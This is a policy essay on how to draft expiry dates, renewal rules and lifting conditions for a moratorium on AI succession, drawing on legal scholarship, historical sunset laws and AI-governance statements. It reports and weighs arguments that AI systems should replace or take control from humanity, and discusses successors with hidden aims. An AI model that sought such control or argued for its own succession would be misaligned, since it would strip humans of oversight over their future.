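# Sunset clauses and amendment rules for a moratorium on AI succession

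## What a moratorium on AI succession is, and the two mistakes it can make

AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity or permanently taking control of the long-term future from it. A moratorium would forbid this for now and let people decide the question later, when they know more about AI systems and about what makes a future good. Someone who dreads succession and someone who hopes for it in two hundred years could both support such a ban. Its rules on expiry, review and repeal matter so much because they would disagree about how it should end.

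Some people advocate AI succession. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes ideas that have gradually gained momentum, from a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead to the work of Daniel Faggella, who opposes human torment and destruction but is open to digital species taking humanity's place. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that such ideologies will do well partly because AI progress is painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable eases that pain. This may explain why people come to hold the view, but it has no bearing on whether the view is right.

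Calls to outlaw succession are much rarer. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that what two prominent enthusiasts for machine successors want "should be criminalized". When the interviewer asked what exactly he would ban, Bengio talked about efforts to build AI rather than about handing over to it. Nobody appears to have published a draft law or treaty against succession itself. The published drafts concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They include the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a draft superintelligence treaty, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposed plan to delay superintelligence that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

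### What counts as succession

People could build superintelligence and still keep control of the future. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill imagines "lapdog" AIs that run the economy safely under human direction, while the question of what civilisation is for stays undecided. Succession could also happen without any leap in capability, if AI systems gradually replaced people in companies, courts and ministries until human choices had little effect. A ban on succession would have to cover this gradual replacement, which a ban on superintelligence would miss.

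Delegation also differs from succession. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft that Kokotajlo posted in March 2026, distinguishes handing off trust, where people rely on AI systems that could betray them, from handing off decisions, where the systems decide on their own. Either can happen without the other. A firm that lets AI run its research has handed off decisions, but only its own, and it can take them back. Succession has to be permanent and much wider in scope.

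A transfer of power to AI is harder to classify when humans keep a legal right to reverse it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), proposes that any early transfer include a legal process for humans to take back power, something like a constitutional convention. If that process would still work decades later, when AI systems are far more capable and humans are out of practice at governing, the transfer isn't succession yet. If it would fail, humans have a right they can't use, and a moratorium should treat the transfer as succession from the start.

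Giving AI systems rights can be hard to distinguish from giving them control. A law against cruelty to AI systems would not shift control, but voting rights could. Bentham's Bulldog points out that digital minds could be so numerous that political rights would eventually give them control of nearly all decisions, and favors this route because it fits the liberal tradition of giving rights to beings whose welfare counts. An effective moratorium would therefore have to limit the voting power of AI systems. If those systems turn out to be conscious, the moratorium would disenfranchise conscious beings, and its supporters should admit that.

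Succession also doesn't require that humans vanish. Bentham's Bulldog floats a compromise in which people keep unrestricted control of the solar system and AI systems direct the rest of the cosmos. That would count as succession, because control of nearly all of the long-term future would have passed permanently to AI systems.

### The long reflection

Most of the case for deferral comes from an older proposal called the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before it takes irreversible steps. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes it the second of three phases. *What is existential security* lays out these phases, in which humanity first gets existential risk low and keeps it low, then reflects, and then goes on to achieve its potential.

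MacAskill's argument starts from past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people's good lives depended on it. People today probably hold views that will look as bad to their descendants. If so, a civilisation that might last for billions of years should spend some of that time checking its views before it commits to them. MacAskill compares ten thousand years of debate to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. He says it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient, very capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it, even though he has sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. He would rather have AI systems produce arguments and leave the judgement to people. But he would postpone succession rather than rule it out, since he allows for a gradual transfer of judgement from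 humans to AI over a very long time.

In the passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord asks that humanity be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what it is aiming at before each bold and potentially irreversible step, but he doesn't require a finished moral theory. He guesses that this would take centuries, during which ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue, and he offers the Renaissance as a model. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects estimates from others that run as far as "thousands or millions of years". These estimates differ by a factor of thousands, so they are little help in setting an expiry date.

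A moratorium on succession requires much less than the long reflection does. It prohibits one class of act, and it can start before anyone has reduced existential risk to near zero. This difference matters because a commenter objected to MichaelA that only a totalitarian world government could stop everybody from taking steps with long-term effects. MichaelA replied that the reflection requires stopping only those steps that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. But MichaelA conceded that nobody seems to have a detailed answer for how to stop a determined actor from taking such a step alone, and the moratorium has the same problem.

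### Two ways to be wrong

One mistake is hasty succession, in which people lift the ban when succession would be bad, or before they understand it. The successors might have hidden aims. They might behave like happy, thoughtful beings but feel nothing, in which case the future would go well for no one. By the time anyone found out, the people with a reason to reverse the decision would have lost the power to do it.

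The other mistake is a permanent human-favouring default, where people never lift the ban even though some form of succession would be good. This looks like the safer mistake because any later generation could repeal the ban, and the only loss would be the delay.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* offers a useful test of how safe a moratorium is. The test is whether an effect could easily have been avoided, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is expected to be. Hasty succession easily meets all three criteria. A ban that a parliament can repeal seems to fail the second, unless the ban changes the people who would repeal it.

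The economist Robin Hanson thinks something like this would happen. He argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) that over centuries without practically irreversible change, people would get used to a static world of value discussion, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place, perhaps for ever.

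His target is the full long reflection, but much of the mechanism also applies to a narrower ban. Enforcing a ban would take inspectors, courts and budgets, and the people doing this work would have careers at stake. Whole professions might survive because the law reserved certain decisions for humans. And everyone voting on repeal in 2200 would have grown up in a society that treated human control as settled. All of this is conjecture, but it is enough to show that "we can always lift it later" is a claim about future politics, which the legal power to repeal can't guarantee.

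### The case against waiting

Several writers deny that a moratorium can be neutral, though a supporter might say it only keeps things as they are while people think.

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most thorough case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He begins with a principle that few would reject: we shouldn't make the lives of future generations much worse to improve our own a little, even when the choice also affects which people come to exist. His example is damaging the climate for economic gain. He then argues that we should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He thinks we must accept both principles or neither, because our choices determine who will exist. We are therefore choosing between better-off and worse-off populations, not making any particular future person better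 or worse off.

Shiller's argument also assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural minds, including consciousness, and that we can leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary bias. Our finite land, energy and effort would then support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings. Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction, by generational replacement or a gradual decline. He rules out forcing this on existing people, and he leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or merely the decent thing to do.

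The part of the paper most relevant to a moratorium is a footnote on the view that we have a duty not to divert history for the worse, but no duty to divert it for the better. Shiller answers that this view needs a trajectory that exists independently of our choices, and that it is not obvious anyone can identify one when the future depends so heavily on what we choose. On that view, enacting a ban means choosing "humans stay in charge" from among the options.

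The footnote seems right, but the main argument is weaker against a moratorium than it first appears. The thesis applies only once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours. Shiller also takes both of his assumptions for granted, saying of artificial consciousness that he can't properly defend it in the paper. A moratorium would give people time to find out whether the assumptions are true and whether we can design such creatures. A reader could accept every step of the argument and still want the ban in place until the assumptions are confirmed, but could not accept keeping it after that.

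Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handoff to AI systems on the grounds that they could make better decisions than people. They could become more virtuous, far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with a period of explosive technological change. People mostly ignore moral conclusions that don't suit them, so they would probably ignore an AI adviser that told them wild animals' suffering matters enormously. Bentham's Bulldog ranks a future optimised for the correct values first, then one run on a compromise between reasonable moral views, then an unguided one that resembles the present, and guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before and that without a handoff we get the unguided one.

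Bentham's Bulldog says plainly that these are guesses. Much depends on whether AI systems can make philosophical progress, and the essay leaves the argument that they can to later pieces. It also calls for evidence of alignment (that the systems have no hidden hostile aims) and a record of good low-stakes decisions before any large transfer, so in practice it too recommends waiting. It objects to a moratorium on the narrower ground that short-term action to prevent handoff lowers the odds that handoff ever happens. Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that handoff is irreversible by noting that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so it isn't obvious why leaving power in human hands, from which it might later pass to AI, is less risky than the reverse.

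The reply has some force against anyone who treats human rule as risk-free, but reversibility is a matter of degree. Humans in power have been replaced and have changed their minds many times. No one has had the chance to observe whether superintelligent systems would return power on request.

Hanson also objects to how much control a delay would require. He argues that many small local choices correlate across people and add up, within decades, to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than guarding against a few localised dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics. A moratorium could avoid this objection if succession were a single event, like the signing of a treaty, but if it came about through a great many separate decisions to let software handle things, the moratorium would have to cover all of them. Bentham's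 Bulldog, who favours a gradual handoff, still expects discrete moments along the way, such as the handover of control of the legal system. A workable moratorium would probably have to focus on such moments.

### What a delay costs

The standard argument for accepting delay comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should care about safety far more than speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He reaches this conclusion despite estimating that each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10^38 potential human lives, if computers can host them. Counting only biological humans, he estimates the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives per second of delay.

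Suppose the resources of space stay usable for a billion years, which is conservative given that galaxies last for billions, and that value builds up evenly over that time. Each year of delay then loses a billionth of the total. An extra percentage point of risk of a ruinous succession loses a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years. A hundred-year moratorium loses one ten-millionth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a ruinous succession by more than that.

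Bostrom was writing about delayed space colonisation, though. His definition of existential risk covers anything that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. AI systems built on Earth plausibly count as such life, so a succession that went well would not be a catastrophe in his sense, and a permanent ban on it might be.

So the length of the ban hardly matters on this reckoning, while the chance that it never ends matters a great deal. A rough inequality makes the trade visible. Let *V* be the value of a future with a good succession and *H* the value of a future that humans run for ever. Let *h* be the probability that the ban turns a bad succession, worth about nothing, into a good one, and *q* the probability that it hardens into permanence and shuts out a good one. Ignoring the tiny cost of delay, the ban is worth having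 if

*h* × *V* > *q* × (*V* − *H*).

If a human-run future is nearly as good as any other, the right-hand side is close to zero and even a clumsy permanent ban does little harm. If Bentham's Bulldog's guesses are roughly correct, *H* is a small fraction of *V*, and the test is roughly whether *h* exceeds *q*. A succession worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering, would strengthen the case for the ban. Nobody can reliably estimate *h* or *q* today, but the wording of the ban affects both.

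Bostrom notes that speed matters more to people who think morality concerns only those who exist now or will exist anyway, because people alive today may die of old age before advanced technology can save them. This is a serious objection to delaying superintelligence, but a weaker one to a ban on succession alone, under which AI systems could still do medical research for human employers.

Lukas Gloor criticizes the idea of option value itself in his essay on priorities for reducing future suffering, which MichaelA also excerpts. People usually argue for survival on the grounds that our descendants will know better, so we should leave the big choices to them. Gloor answers that if careful, compassionate people end up in control, most bad futures will already have been avoided. He sees the danger in cases where events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge. He was discussing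 extinction risk, but a moratorium has the same weakness, because it keeps the option open without making anyone fit to use it. When an interviewer asked Ord whether the long reflection might end up looking like politics, he agreed that present political discourse is very poor and said that people would have to try very hard to do better.

### The parts of a rule of change

A drafter can control the procedure for changing the ban. The default outcome is what happens to the ban if nobody acts or no proposal wins enough votes. The timing rules set when the question comes up and whether anyone can raise it sooner. The threshold is the share of votes needed to change, lift or renew the ban, and the electorate is whoever can cast those votes, which raises the uncomfortable question of whether to include AI systems. The same threshold can have opposite effects depending on the default. If any decision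 needs two-thirds of the votes and the ban continues by default, 34 per cent of voters can keep it for ever, which is what Hanson fears. If the ban expires by default, the same 34 per cent can end it by blocking renewal, and hasty succession becomes the more likely mistake. For options that would close off many others, Ord suggests delaying the power to choose them or requiring a large supermajority, rather than prohibiting them permanently. Someone must still decide what happens if the supermajority isn't reached.

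## Expiry dates and what happens when they arrive

A ban with a sunset clause ends on a date written into the law unless legislators have voted to renew it. As Gersen points out in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), a sunset clause changes only the default. Legislators can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one, so in principle either could last a year or a century. But passing any law is hard, so the side that needs a new vote is at a disadvantage.

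### From enactment to the last day

Suppose a parliament bans AI succession in 2030 for ten years. The expiry date matters even before the law passes, because opponents have less to lose from a temporary ban than from a permanent one. In Gersen's calculation, a permanent law that is worth *v* a year to some group has a total value of *v*/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor applied for each year of waiting. A law that expires after *n* years is worth a fraction 1 − δⁿ of that total. With δ at 0.95, a ten-year law has about 40 per cent of the value of a permanent one, and a five-year law about 23 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to losses, so a company that expects the ban to cost it money should fight a ten-year ban less than half as hard as a permanent one, provided it believes the ban will end on schedule.

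Supporters have to defend the law against repeal until it expires. Congress passed the first federal bankruptcy law in 1800 for five years and repealed it after three. Few opponents will bother attacking a three-year ban in its second year, since blocking renewal is easier, but they will spend the first several years of a ten-year ban fighting it as though it were permanent.

As 2040 approaches, the burden of passing a law shifts from those who want to end the ban to those who want to keep it. Its supporters now have to find a majority, get past the committees and, in a system like the American one, win both chambers and the president. The expiry date does at least put the subject on the agenda, whatever the leaders of the day would prefer. By a count that Gersen cites, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of committee chairs in Congress in 1992.

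Members of the First Congress argued about whether to put an expiry date in the Impost Act, a customs law. Some thought a date was pointless because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry, a representative from Massachusetts, replied that without one the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. He was right, but with a date the president or a single chamber can block the renewal instead. A moratorium with a sunset clause would therefore expire if the president or either chamber refused to renew it, even if most voters and most legislators still wanted it.

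With most laws, a mistaken expiry can be fixed. If Congress lets a tax credit lapse in December, it can restore the credit in January and backdate it. But restoring and backdating a lapsed moratorium couldn't undo a permanent handover of control to AI that happened in the meantime.

### Hamilton's army and Jefferson's nineteen years

The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in Federalist 26, an essay written to win support for the Constitution. He argued that Congress would have to consider at least once every two years whether to keep an army, and that members would have to vote in front of their constituents. Each vote would also let the opposition party raise the alarm. Hamilton thought that people plotting against liberty might win such a vote once, but would struggle to keep winning for years.

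Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A law that plainly harms the public may not be so hard to repeal. Legislators may also pass temporary laws more readily and examine them less closely at renewal, in which case a bad policy could continue through a series of temporary laws.

A bigger problem with applying Hamilton's argument to a moratorium is that expiry would have the opposite effect. If Congress deadlocks under his rule, the army loses its funding and the danger ends, whereas a deadlock over renewing a moratorium would end the protection. A closer parallel would be to leave the ban without an expiry date and put one on each permission to give AI systems authority. A statute that let AI systems decide welfare appeals, for instance, would lapse every two years unless legislators renewed it. This works only for powers that people could still take back, which fall short of succession.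 But gradual replacement would consist largely of handing over such powers, at least in its early stages, and under Hamilton's rule legislators would have to keep voting to renew each one.

Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that every law should expire, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that constitutions and laws naturally expire after that time. He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute for expiry. Representation is unequal and factions capture assemblies, so he considered a law of limited duration much easier to manage than one that needed repealing.

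Madison answered in February 1790 that if a government had to be renewed on a fixed date, people might fail to renew it in time, leaving no lawful authority. Such a government would also lose the respect people give old institutions, and each deadline might create factions that would not otherwise form. He expected violent struggles over property as laws ran out, and thought the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewd. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may fairly owe something in return. He preferred to assume that people who leave a law in place have agreed to it.

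Madison accepted expiry dates for ordinary laws. According to Gersen, he predicted at the Constitutional Convention that doubtful measures would come to include them, and he later argued successfully for one in the Impost Act. He objected to putting expiry dates on the rules that everything else depends on. A ban on AI succession seems more like one of those rules than like a customs duty, and his worry about a gap applies to it especially strongly. Jefferson's argument still counts against a permanent ban, since most people alive in 2100 will have had no say in it. But they would also have had no say in a succession that happened in 2050, and they would be unable to undo it.

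### Whether a date wins votes

Drafters often add a sunset clause because they need the votes, and there is some evidence that this works in Congress. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly selected bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31 per cent of the bills had some time limit. Bills with sunset provisions passed 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for permanent bills. Fagan and Bilgel's model, which assumes that sunsets reduce the effort needed to pass a law, implies that adding one to a bill with no other time limit raises its chance of passing by about 60 per cent. The raw gap could have other causes, since legislators don't attach sunsets at random, and the study can't show whether opponents softened.

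Underhill and Ayres tested that directly in an experiment on 1,639 American adults, recruited in 2019 through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read about one proposed law, meant either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposal was liberal, neutral or conservative. They also varied whether it had no sunset, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

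Neither kind of sunset raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more supportive of them. Conservatives did not become more supportive of liberal laws, and the "suckers" in the title refers to this difference. Both kinds also made people think Congress was less likely to keep a law that had failed.

The asymmetry is too uncertain to rely on. The effect was only marginally significant in the simplest model that included it, and the researchers didn't correct for running many tests. The sample was 52 per cent liberal and 34 per cent conservative, and the study was too small to give reliable results for either camp alone. Underhill and Ayres also admit that both policy goals were fairly liberal. It isn't obvious how a split over Medicaid would translate into one over AI succession.

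The lack of an overall effect and a follow-up analysis of committed partisans are more useful to a drafter. Among the 212 Democrats with the most extreme liberal views and the 122 Republicans with the most extreme conservative ones, a sunset made no difference to support for the other side's laws. These groups are small, but someone who believes that replacing humanity is a moral duty, or that it would be the worst crime in history, is probably more like them than like the average respondent. A sunset clause might help a moratorium pass a legislature, where members trade votes and expect to bargain again, but it probably wouldn't win over the people who care most.

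### Whether a date makes legislators learn

The better argument for an expiry date is that people will know more when it arrives. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit problems where the first decision is likely to be wrong and a right answer exists to be found. Legislators voting at renewal have at least as much information as those who voted at enactment. He compares this to venture capital, where investors fund projects in stages so they can abandon one that is going badly.

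Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunset clauses help legislators act on new information in practice. Legislators can also revise a permanent law when the facts change. Her example is the US ban on travel by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and lifted in 2008 after scientific opinion had shifted. When a sunset date arrives, legislators may ignore what they have learned, because the interest groups that wanted the law come back each time to defend it.

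Gersen had already conceded much of this. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on whom employers hired. But it refused to extend a tax break for employer-provided legal services, which ended in 1992. He found that legislators renewed some laws by changing only the date, while they scrutinized others as closely as any new bill. Kysar's case rests heavily on tax law, where legislators often use sunsets to make tax cuts look cheaper on paper, and she accepts that her objections are weaker for emergency and experimental laws. A moratorium meant to help people learn something is closer to the experimental kind.

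Gersen also argues that people overestimate new and vivid dangers, so a law passed in a panic should lapse once people have calmed down. Kysar answers that people underestimate dangers too, because they tolerate risks they already live with and care more about losses now than about larger losses later. Suppose a legislature bans succession after an AI system causes a disaster, and five years later few people worry about it. The renewal vote would come out the same way whether the original fear was exaggerated or the memory has faded while the danger has grown.

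According to Gersen, repeated votes might also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish at the next renewal anyone who misled them at the last. Kysar replies that repeated contact can just as easily lead legislators to serve the lobbyists. The threat of punishment also works only while lobbyists expect another vote. AI developers would hold much of the evidence about whether their systems were safe to put in charge, and if a false claim got the moratorium lifted, succession could follow and leave no later vote at which to punish them.

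Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, under which agencies closed unless legislators renewed them, and more than thirty other states followed within a few years. According to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite, twelve states later dropped their sunset reviews because they cost too much, attracted intensive lobbying, drew little public participation and rarely led to the expected closures.

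Tanner Jones and the economist Ryan Quandt reached a much more favourable result in a 2025 paper, *An Iridescent Sunset*, which Quandt summarises for the Archbridge Institute. Using about sixty years of data, they compared states that adopted sunset laws with states that didn't. On average, adoption was associated with a rise in real output per head of about 27 per cent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains tapered off after about five years.

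The 27 per cent figure is hard to believe. Spread over a decade, it would mean that a procedure for reviewing agencies added 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the usual American rate. Quandt reports that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller when he and Jones leave out states without a good match, and that some groups of adopters show small or negative effects. Only four states put expiry dates on regulations rather than agencies. Among them Tennessee stands out, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per head.

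Economic output is a poor measure of whether a moratorium is working. Quandt attributes the tapering to early reviews clearing out a backlog of low-value agencies, after which the surviving ones learned how to get through. That explanation might carry over to a moratorium. If it does, the moratorium would get its closest scrutiny at the first renewal vote, when people knew least.

### Two laws that reached their dates

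In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic firearms, which the statute called assault weapons, for ten years. It also required the attorney general to study, before the ban expired, whether it affected violent crime and drug trafficking. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to another gun bill, then voted down the whole bill. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September, seven weeks before a presidential election. Gersen cites press coverage that blamed the lapse on election-year politics and lobbying by the National Rifle Association.

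Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and scheduled about half of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Critics used the deadline to press for limits on roving wiretaps and on searches that the target learns about only later, while others wanted to make the temporary powers permanent. Congress couldn't agree and passed a short extension. In March 2006 it renewed most of the powers and removed the expiry date from most of those. It kept extending the few that still had dates until June 2015, when they lapsed and Congress restored them within days. They lapsed again in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill.

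So a law that people remember as endlessly renewed also ended, in part, through deadlock. The two cases don't show that sunset clauses lead to either expiry or renewal, but in both 2004 and 2006 the better-organised side at the deadline got what it wanted. In 2004 gun owners had a powerful lobby, while the people the weapons ban might have protected were scattered, and most didn't know they were in that group. In 2006 the better-organised side was the security agencies and the White House, which wanted to keep their powers.

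On that pattern, a new moratorium on succession would resemble the weapons ban, because a few companies would stand to gain if it lapsed, while the benefits of keeping it would be spread across everyone, including people not yet born. An old moratorium might look more like the PATRIOT Act, because by then an enforcement agency and entire professions would depend on it. Two American laws are weak evidence, but the pattern fits what Kysar says about small groups with a lot at stake defeating an inattentive public.

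### Ways a succession ban could go wrong at its date

Deadlock is the simplest way the ban could lapse unintentionally. A majority might want to keep it but disagree about changes, with one chamber insisting on an exemption for military systems and the other refusing. If the chambers had not agreed by the expiry date, the sunset clause would end the ban without anyone having voted for succession. How likely this is depends partly on the share of votes that renewal requires.

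Even a successful renewal may require concessions. Kysar argues that the constant threat of expiry lets legislators extract more from interest groups that want a law to continue. A moratorium's supporters would face this threat, and its opponents could demand a concession for each renewal. One renewal might include an exemption for AI systems that run courts, and the next might include voting rights for some digital minds. After several rounds, the ban could still be in force but prohibit very little. Critics of the PATRIOT Act used this kind of leverage to seek protection from surveillance, but with a moratorium the leverage would belong to those who wanted succession sooner.

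Developers would also prepare for the expiry date. A ban on handing over control needn't prohibit preparing to do so, and a company that expected the law to lapse in 2040 could have its systems installed and its contracts signed by 2039. Kysar gives an example from tax law of how such expectations spread. In 2004 Congress gave American companies a one-time deduction on profits they brought home from abroad. Its tax staff predicted that companies would expect another deduction and keep later profits overseas while they waited for it, so they added about $1 billion to the estimated cost. If a moratorium lapsed once, even for a week, developers would have grounds to plan for it to lapse again.

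Both scholars warn that such planning distorts the evidence for the renewal vote. People who expect a costly rule to end soon won't make long-term investments to comply with it, so the rule performs worse than a permanent version would have. Training a judge or a senior engineer takes a decade or more. If young people expect AI to take over those jobs when the ban ends in five years, fewer will train, and there will be a shortage of competent humans when the date arrives. Legislators could then take this shortage as proof that human control had failed. This scenario is speculative, but it requires only that people believe the ban will end on schedule.

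Gersen concludes that temporary laws produce better information when they don't change private incentives and give outside research time to develop. A moratorium would meet that standard fairly well for research on whether AI systems are conscious, which could carry on much as before whatever the expiry date. But evidence about how well humans govern without handing over control would be unreliable, because the expiry date would affect how hard they tried.

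The opposite failure is that renewal becomes a habit. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 set up a three-year government backstop for insurers, although, as Gersen notes, the reinsurance market had already largely recovered by the time it passed. Congress has renewed it four times, most recently until the end of 2027. Gersen also mentions temporary laws to help Japan's textile industry adjust, which the government extended or re-enacted for twenty years. The same could happen to a moratorium. By its fifth renewal, few legislators would remember the original arguments, and they might debate it for only an afternoon. The moratorium would then in effect be the permanent human-favouring default, though still called temporary, and supporters could always tell objectors to wait for the next vote.

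### Choosing the term

AI is changing too fast for a long term to seem reasonable, because legislators who set one today can't know what sort of systems will exist when it ends. METR, a research group, measures the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time for a stricter version of the measure at a little over four months. At one doubling every four months, the length would double fifteen times during a five-year term, growing from one hour to about sixteen years of a person's working time. A projection that long isn't reliable, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable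 for tasks of more than sixteen hours.

How much a ban would slow AI progress depends on what it prohibits. Outlawing the development of superintelligence would slow progress directly, so a term based on today's pace would be too short. Outlawing only succession would leave companies free to build more capable systems, and would slow them mainly by removing the prospect of putting those systems permanently in charge.

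The pace of AI progress is also a poor guide to how quickly people will learn much of what they need to know, including whether AI systems have experiences, whether such systems would keep their promises once nobody could enforce them, and what makes a future good. More capable AI might help with these questions, but there is no reason to expect answers to arrive at the rate at which task lengths double. Fast progress is a reason to review the ban often, which can be done without letting it expire.

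Short terms also carry a risk that compounds. If each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, a ban with five-year terms has about a 38 per cent chance (0.95¹⁹) of lasting a century, because it needs nineteen renewals. With twenty-year terms it needs four, and the chance is 81 per cent. With annual renewal the chance is under 1 per cent. For five-year terms to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the century, each renewal would have to succeed 99.4 per cent of the time. These figures treat renewals as independent, which real votes aren't, and renewals may get easier as they become routine. Someone would also still have to act after a lapse for succession to happen. Even so, a five-year term is a serious gamble for someone who fears a hasty handover, even if it seems cautious to someone who fears a permanent ban.

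In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a much longer term for a related ban, a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology (artificial conscious experience) until 2050. It would prohibit research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He worries that people might create huge numbers of minds that can suffer before they understand what they are doing. He treats the date as provisional. Research during the moratorium would gradually refine the ban, and could lead people to repeal it before 2050 or continue it afterwards.

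Metzinger's ban covers the creation of minds but does not regulate succession itself, so AI systems that feel nothing could still take control. But its twenty-nine-year term would give a research programme time to produce results, and many of the people who agreed to the ban would live to see it end. The term is ten years longer than Jefferson would have allowed.

If a succession ban must have an expiry date, a term about as long as the one Metzinger proposed seems better than the five or ten years common in ordinary legislation. On Bostrom's reckoning, an extra twenty years of delay matters very little compared with a small change in the risk of a ruinous succession. The main drawback of a long term is that a mistaken ban has more time to become a habit, though interim reviews might reduce that risk. The renewal vote should also come well before the expiry date. If legislators voted in the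 twenty-fifth year of a thirty-year ban, a deadlock would leave them five years, including at least one election, to try again.

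## Lifting the ban when stated conditions are met

A ban's drafters can also specify what people must learn before they may permit succession, and name someone to certify that they have learned it. The drafters decide whether the certificate ends the ban once signed or only lets legislators vote on ending it, which would let them refuse if they think the certifier was wrong. The ban continues until someone signs the certificate, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to lift it.

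Stated conditions suit a moratorium better than an expiry date, which would end the ban whether or not anyone had learned anything. The hard part is wording the conditions. Someone drafting in 2030 might have to describe a discovery made in 2070, about machines that don't exist yet, precisely enough that people who badly want different answers will agree on whether it has happened.

### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

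The best-known attempt to set conditions for lifting an AI ban concerns superintelligence rather than succession. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place at least until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The letter doesn't require a government to lift the prohibition once both conditions are met, and it doesn't say who would judge whether they have been.

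To measure the consensus, someone would have to choose a group of experts, the share of them who must agree, and the level of risk they may accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If the rule had required most researchers to put the chance below 10 per cent, that result would have met it in 2023, when nobody claimed to know how to control a superintelligence. But the survey had several questions about extreme outcomes, and on another wording the share was 51 per cent, which would not have met the rule.

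The experts would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it can be. They might trust a method and still doubt that companies racing each other would follow it.

Public buy-in looks easier to assess, since pollsters regularly measure opinion. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette Insights, 2025) polled 2,000 American adults a few weeks before the Statement came out and classed 64 per cent as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That figure combines 30 per cent who would never allow it with 34 per cent who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Both groups support a ban for now, but they disagree about whether it should ever end. If "strong" buy-in meant three-quarters of the public, and the 30 per cent never changed their minds, no scientific result could satisfy the condition. A two-thirds rule would need support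 from about 95 per cent of everyone else.

The results here also depend on which question is asked. In the same poll, 67 per cent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

Readers of the Statement disagree about whether the prohibition would ever end. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, says in the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The policy writer Dean Ball read it differently. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as saying that he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence.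 The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it.

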